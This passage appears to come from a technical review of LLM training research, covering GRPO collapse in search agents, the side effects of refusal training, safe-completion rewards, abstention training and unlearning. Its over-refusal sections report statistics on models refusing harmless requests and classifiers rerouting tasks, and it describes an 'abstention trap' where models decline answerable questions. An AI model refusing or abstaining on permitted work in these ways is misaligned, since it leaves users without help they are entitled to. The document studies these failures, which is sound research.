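Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found this problem in GRPO. After a single training step, the probability of some correct answers barely rose or even fell. The wrong answers to those questions were often almost right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Removing all penalties raised the probability of most correct answers much more, but lowered average performance by 1.3%. Weakening the penalty only on the tokens that most held back the correct answers worked better, and improved results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

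The problem is worse in models that use a search engine. In a later study, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions using search. The probability of correct responses hardly changed for about the first 60 steps, then declined slowly while the scores kept improving. After about step 120, the probability fell sharply, the training collapsed, and the models began to write random, meaningless tokens.

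A response in these experiments usually begins with a search query. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO gives every token in a response the same reward or penalty, so it penalized good searches for mistakes that came later. Search results also differ from the text a model would write itself, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next.

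Within preference and reinforcement training, this collapse most closely matches the worry about unreliable regions. Squeezing does not describe it well, because squeezing makes a model more certain of its top choice, while these models became less certain as probability spread more and more widely over the vocabulary. Low confidence made the next penalties stronger, which lowered confidence further.

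Deng and colleagues stopped the cycle by adding a term to the loss. The term acts only when a whole query or answer that the training should preserve becomes less likely, and then only on the tokens responsible. Average scores were 37% higher than with ordinary GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model and 45% higher for the 3-billion-parameter one, partly because the ordinary training failed so badly.

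## Does refusal training make a model's other answers worse?

When a user asks for instructions for a weapon, a model with refusal training writes a short apology instead. The worry that vetoes push models into unreliable, low-probability outputs fits this case badly, because developers train the model on what to write instead. If refusal training does harm, the harm will probably be refusals of harmless requests, weaker performance on other tasks, or changes in factual accuracy.

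### Training supplies the replacement

The simplest form of refusal training pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to predict the refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate version that OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. A model receives a request and the written safety policy, reasons about whether to comply, and answers. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. Reinforcement learning follows.

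A training step towards a refusal is a penalty step in reverse, so it raises the refusal's logit and lowers all the others. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refuses 5% and does something else 5%. Masking compliance would raise refusals and other responses to 50% each. Three training steps with λ = 1 would instead shift probability mainly to refusals, resulting in 72% refusals, 21% compliance and 7% other responses.

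Models also learn to refuse very quickly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on ten examples from each of three datasets in turn. The average share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%. Ten examples are too few to teach a new skill, so the model must already have known how to refuse. Refusals are familiar, fluent text, which makes them a poor example of an unreliable tail. (Training that penalises one refusal in favour of another can still backfire, as Razin and colleagues found.)

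### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The older standard tests for it are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, which cover ten sensitive categories. A judge model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal.

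Current models rarely fail these older tests. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in August 2026. The models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests. Companies' own tests also give low figures. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes Anthropic's refusal rates for harmless requests as 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

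*SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new prompts and finds that models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Scores on XSTest barely correlated with scores on the new prompts, so a low refusal rate on one set of prompts is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

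Training data can weaken this link. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The middle columns show how often each version refused harmless requests in three tests.

| Safety training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 8% | 52% |
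| Without harmless lookalikes | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99% |
| With harmless lookalikes | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96% |

The added examples roughly halved the average over-refusal rate and lowered safety by three points, but the rate was still nearly five times that of the untrained model. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Training on ten harmful examples from one dataset made their model refuse 56% of the safe XSTest prompts, while training on the full dataset, which also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests, reduced this to 19%. Over-refusal therefore looks like a problem of generalisation, in which the model gives well-written refusals to harmless requests.

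Some blocks come from separate software rather than from the model's training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, safety classifiers sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Fable 5's own over-refusal rates as very low. The classifiers make the service less useful on the tasks they reroute, but they aren't evidence that refusal training damaged the model.

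### The safety tax

Refusal training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that had learned to reason from worked examples, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every example had the same short line of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, a larger model had written long reasoning for each request.

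| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal left the model worse at maths and science questions than it had been before reasoning training. These questions were harmless, so the model must have lost something more general than its willingness to answer. One likely cause is that training on 1,000 copies of a short thought taught it to think briefly about everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between safety and reasoning may be unavoidable, but later results don't support this.

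Xie and colleagues argue that training pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning because other models or people had written the examples. To fix this, they have the model rephrase each example in its own words before training on it. This raised the average reasoning score after DirectRefusal training from 18.5% to 48.7%, compared with 57.8% before any safety training. The safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%.

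With more rephrased examples in the training data, the model's maths answers were more accurate and more similar to its original ones. But rephrasing also replaced one fixed thought with many different ones, and that variety may explain part of the recovery. On STAR-1, a dataset with more varied reasoning, rephrasing raised the score only from 40.7% to 44.1%. The figures are also rough, since what appears to be the same setting, 600 examples without rephrasing, gave 16.4% on MATH500 in one experiment and 29.0% in another.

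Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal examples unchanged and limited how far training could alter the weights. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose inner dimension is the rank r, and α sets the size of the change. At rank 1, the change to a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix depends on 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Training three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters this way made their responses about as safe as full training did. Their scores on maths, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models, with slight drops in a few cases.

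This is strong evidence that learning to refuse need not damage reasoning, since training on the same refusals did far less harm when it was more restricted in what else it could change. But the method did not work well on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, where the goal was to preserve instruction-following rather than reasoning.

Sun and colleagues approach the problem through the direction of each training step. Let g_s be the step that safety training would take and g_r the step that would improve reasoning. If their dot product is negative, the safety step makes reasoning worse, and the method removes the conflicting part:

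g̃_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected step is (0, 2), which still moves towards safety but no longer against reasoning. The correction is exact only for very small steps, and it protects only what the reasoning examples cover.

The training also included maths and programming problems. Average scores on maths, programming and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in the 14-billion-parameter one, so the safety tax almost disappeared. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety lowered scores by only 3.8 points in the smaller model and 0.9 in the larger. That fits Xie and colleagues' explanation, because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has written itself. Removing the correction lowered the smaller model's MATH500 score by only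 2.5 points, so the correction probably accounts for a small part of the difference from the original safety tax.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or refuse it. This works poorly for questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues introduced "safe completions", which OpenAI used in GPT-5. A model trained this way can answer fully, answer without operational detail, or decline and offer alternatives.

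During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. A working guide to stealing a car might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of common methods, which OpenAI's policy allows, might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The veto now covers only the harmful part of the answer, and the reward is highest for the most helpful safe answer.

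Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in this part of their training. The new method made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and kept safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. Much of that last gain comes from the scoring, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

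Human reviewers provided a more independent check because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The new method also made unsafe answers less harmful. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These results show that a narrower veto can preserve more useful content. They don't show whether the partial answers were more or less accurate, because neither score directly measures factual accuracy.

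### Does refusal interfere with facts?

Refusal and factual accuracy may depend on some of the same parts of a model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attention head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct contributed to false answers and to refusals. Attention heads select which earlier tokens a model draws on. The heads that contributed to false answers overlapped notably with those that contributed to refusals.

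They also changed the model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful. The strongest change raised its score on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the model then complied with most harmful requests. A medium-strength change raised the score to 20.2%, and the model complied with 28% of the harmful requests in one test and 41% in another. Only the two mildest changes had little effect on either truthfulness or refusals.

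Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses factual knowledge as a side effect. Their experiments mostly test the reverse, in which making a model more truthful weakens its refusals. A large enough change to a model's internal activity might also weaken refusals, even if refusal has no special link to factual knowledge. To show that refusal training causes false answers, researchers would need to compare a model's accuracy before and after that training, excluding questions it declines to answer.

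### Learning to say "I don't know"

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, even those it might be able to answer correctly. Abstention training is meant to replace guesses with responses such as "I don't know." The two kinds of training produce similar sentences but should have opposite effects on factual accuracy.

Ordinary rewards encourage guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1, training doesn't favor abstaining over answering wrongly. It instead proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is then 2*p* − 1, so it should answer only when *p* is above 50%. If abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *a*)/2, which is 70% when *a* is 0.4. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning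 When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) confirms in several models that adjusting the reward for abstaining trades off accuracy against fewer false answers.

A drop in false answers doesn't by itself prove that the training worked. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 70 wrong, then learns to abstain on 55. If it picks those 55 questions at random, it gives about 14 right and 31 wrong answers, and is no more reliable when it answers than before. If it abstains only where it would have been wrong, it keeps all 30 right answers and gives 15 wrong ones.

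The evidence suggests that models can abstain selectively. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training, even on questions it got wrong. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's factual questions and 27.5% of GPQA's, mostly when it was uncertain. According to the paper, Qwen3 could already express uncertainty, so training only had to make it do so more often. In *TIAR* (2026), Pan, Zhao and colleagues report that their method fully preserved the original accuracy and handled abstention better than a fixed three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets.

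A fixed reward can also teach a model to abstain even when it could find the right answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Suppose GRPO compares eight answers to one question. If seven are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention scores best, so the model abstains more. Once all eight are abstentions, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from them and may never find the right answer. In *KARL*'s tests, this kept accuracy from improving and could even lower it.

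### Removing knowledge with and without a replacement

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as facts about a private person, from a trained model. Some methods only suppress the unwanted text, while others also teach the model a replacement, so we can compare them to test whether leaving out the replacement causes harm.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, made two models forget 200 public figures. Gradient ascent makes text about a person less likely, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a more stable version of it. Other methods trained the models to say they didn't know, to say they couldn't answer, or to give invented facts. The first two columns show accuracy in Llama-3-8B, and the last two show how well each model avoided false information on HaluEval, a test of unrelated material.

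| Training | Forgotten people | Unrelated facts | HaluEval, Llama 3 8B | HaluEval, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.1% | 70.8% | 81.9% |
| Suppression: gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| Suppression: NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% | 79.5% |
| "I don't know": imitation | 51.7% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| "I don't know": DPO | 45.2% | 68.9% | 91.8% | 71.5% |
| Invented facts: imitation | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% | 70.6% |
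| Invented facts: DPO | 36.8% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| Invented facts: AltPO | 28.1% | 52.8% | 45.4% | 56.6% |

Training on invented facts did by far the most damage. Ye and colleagues call this "hallucination spillover", because a model that learns to make things up about one group of people also does so elsewhere. Some of the invented facts contradicted each other, such as two different birthplaces for the same author. Making them consistent improved forgetting but hardly changed the TruthfulQA score, and TriviaQA accuracy fell from 47.5% to 44.1%.

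The results for "I don't know" are mixed. Llama showed large gains, but these may be an artefact because Ye and colleagues suspect that HaluEval's scoring favours a model that refuses too often. In Mistral, both versions lowered the score.

Suppression alone lowered HaluEval scores by only 2 to 5 points, so a bad replacement was much worse than none. But HaluEval covers unrelated material and doesn't test what a model says when asked about a forgotten person, which is where a missing replacement should matter most.

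*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Coding models sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because attackers can publish malware under those names. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to avoid invented names, to favour valid names it had produced itself, or both. All three versions also kept the surrounding code close to the original, because an early version without this safeguard severely damaged the model's coding ability.

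| Training | Suggested packages that don't exist | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| Suppress invented names | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Reinforce valid names | 12.1% | 68.1% |
| Both | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| Gradient ascent on invented names | 7.2% | 67.0% |

Suppressing invented names reduced errors even without supplying valid replacements, and plain gradient ascent did better than the researchers' own suppression-only version. Supplying valid names as well reduced errors much further. The test used only 40 prompts, all rewordings of 20 that the researchers had chosen because they produced many invented names, so the rates don't represent ordinary use. In a larger, 16-billion-parameter model, the error rate also fell, from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%.

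One prompt asked for a Python web framework that supports two standard interfaces, WSGI and ASGI. The model at first recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", packages that don't exist. During training, the probabilities of these invented names fell towards zero, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from almost nothing to near certainty. Masking the invented names instead would have left the real packages' odds against every other wrong name unchanged.
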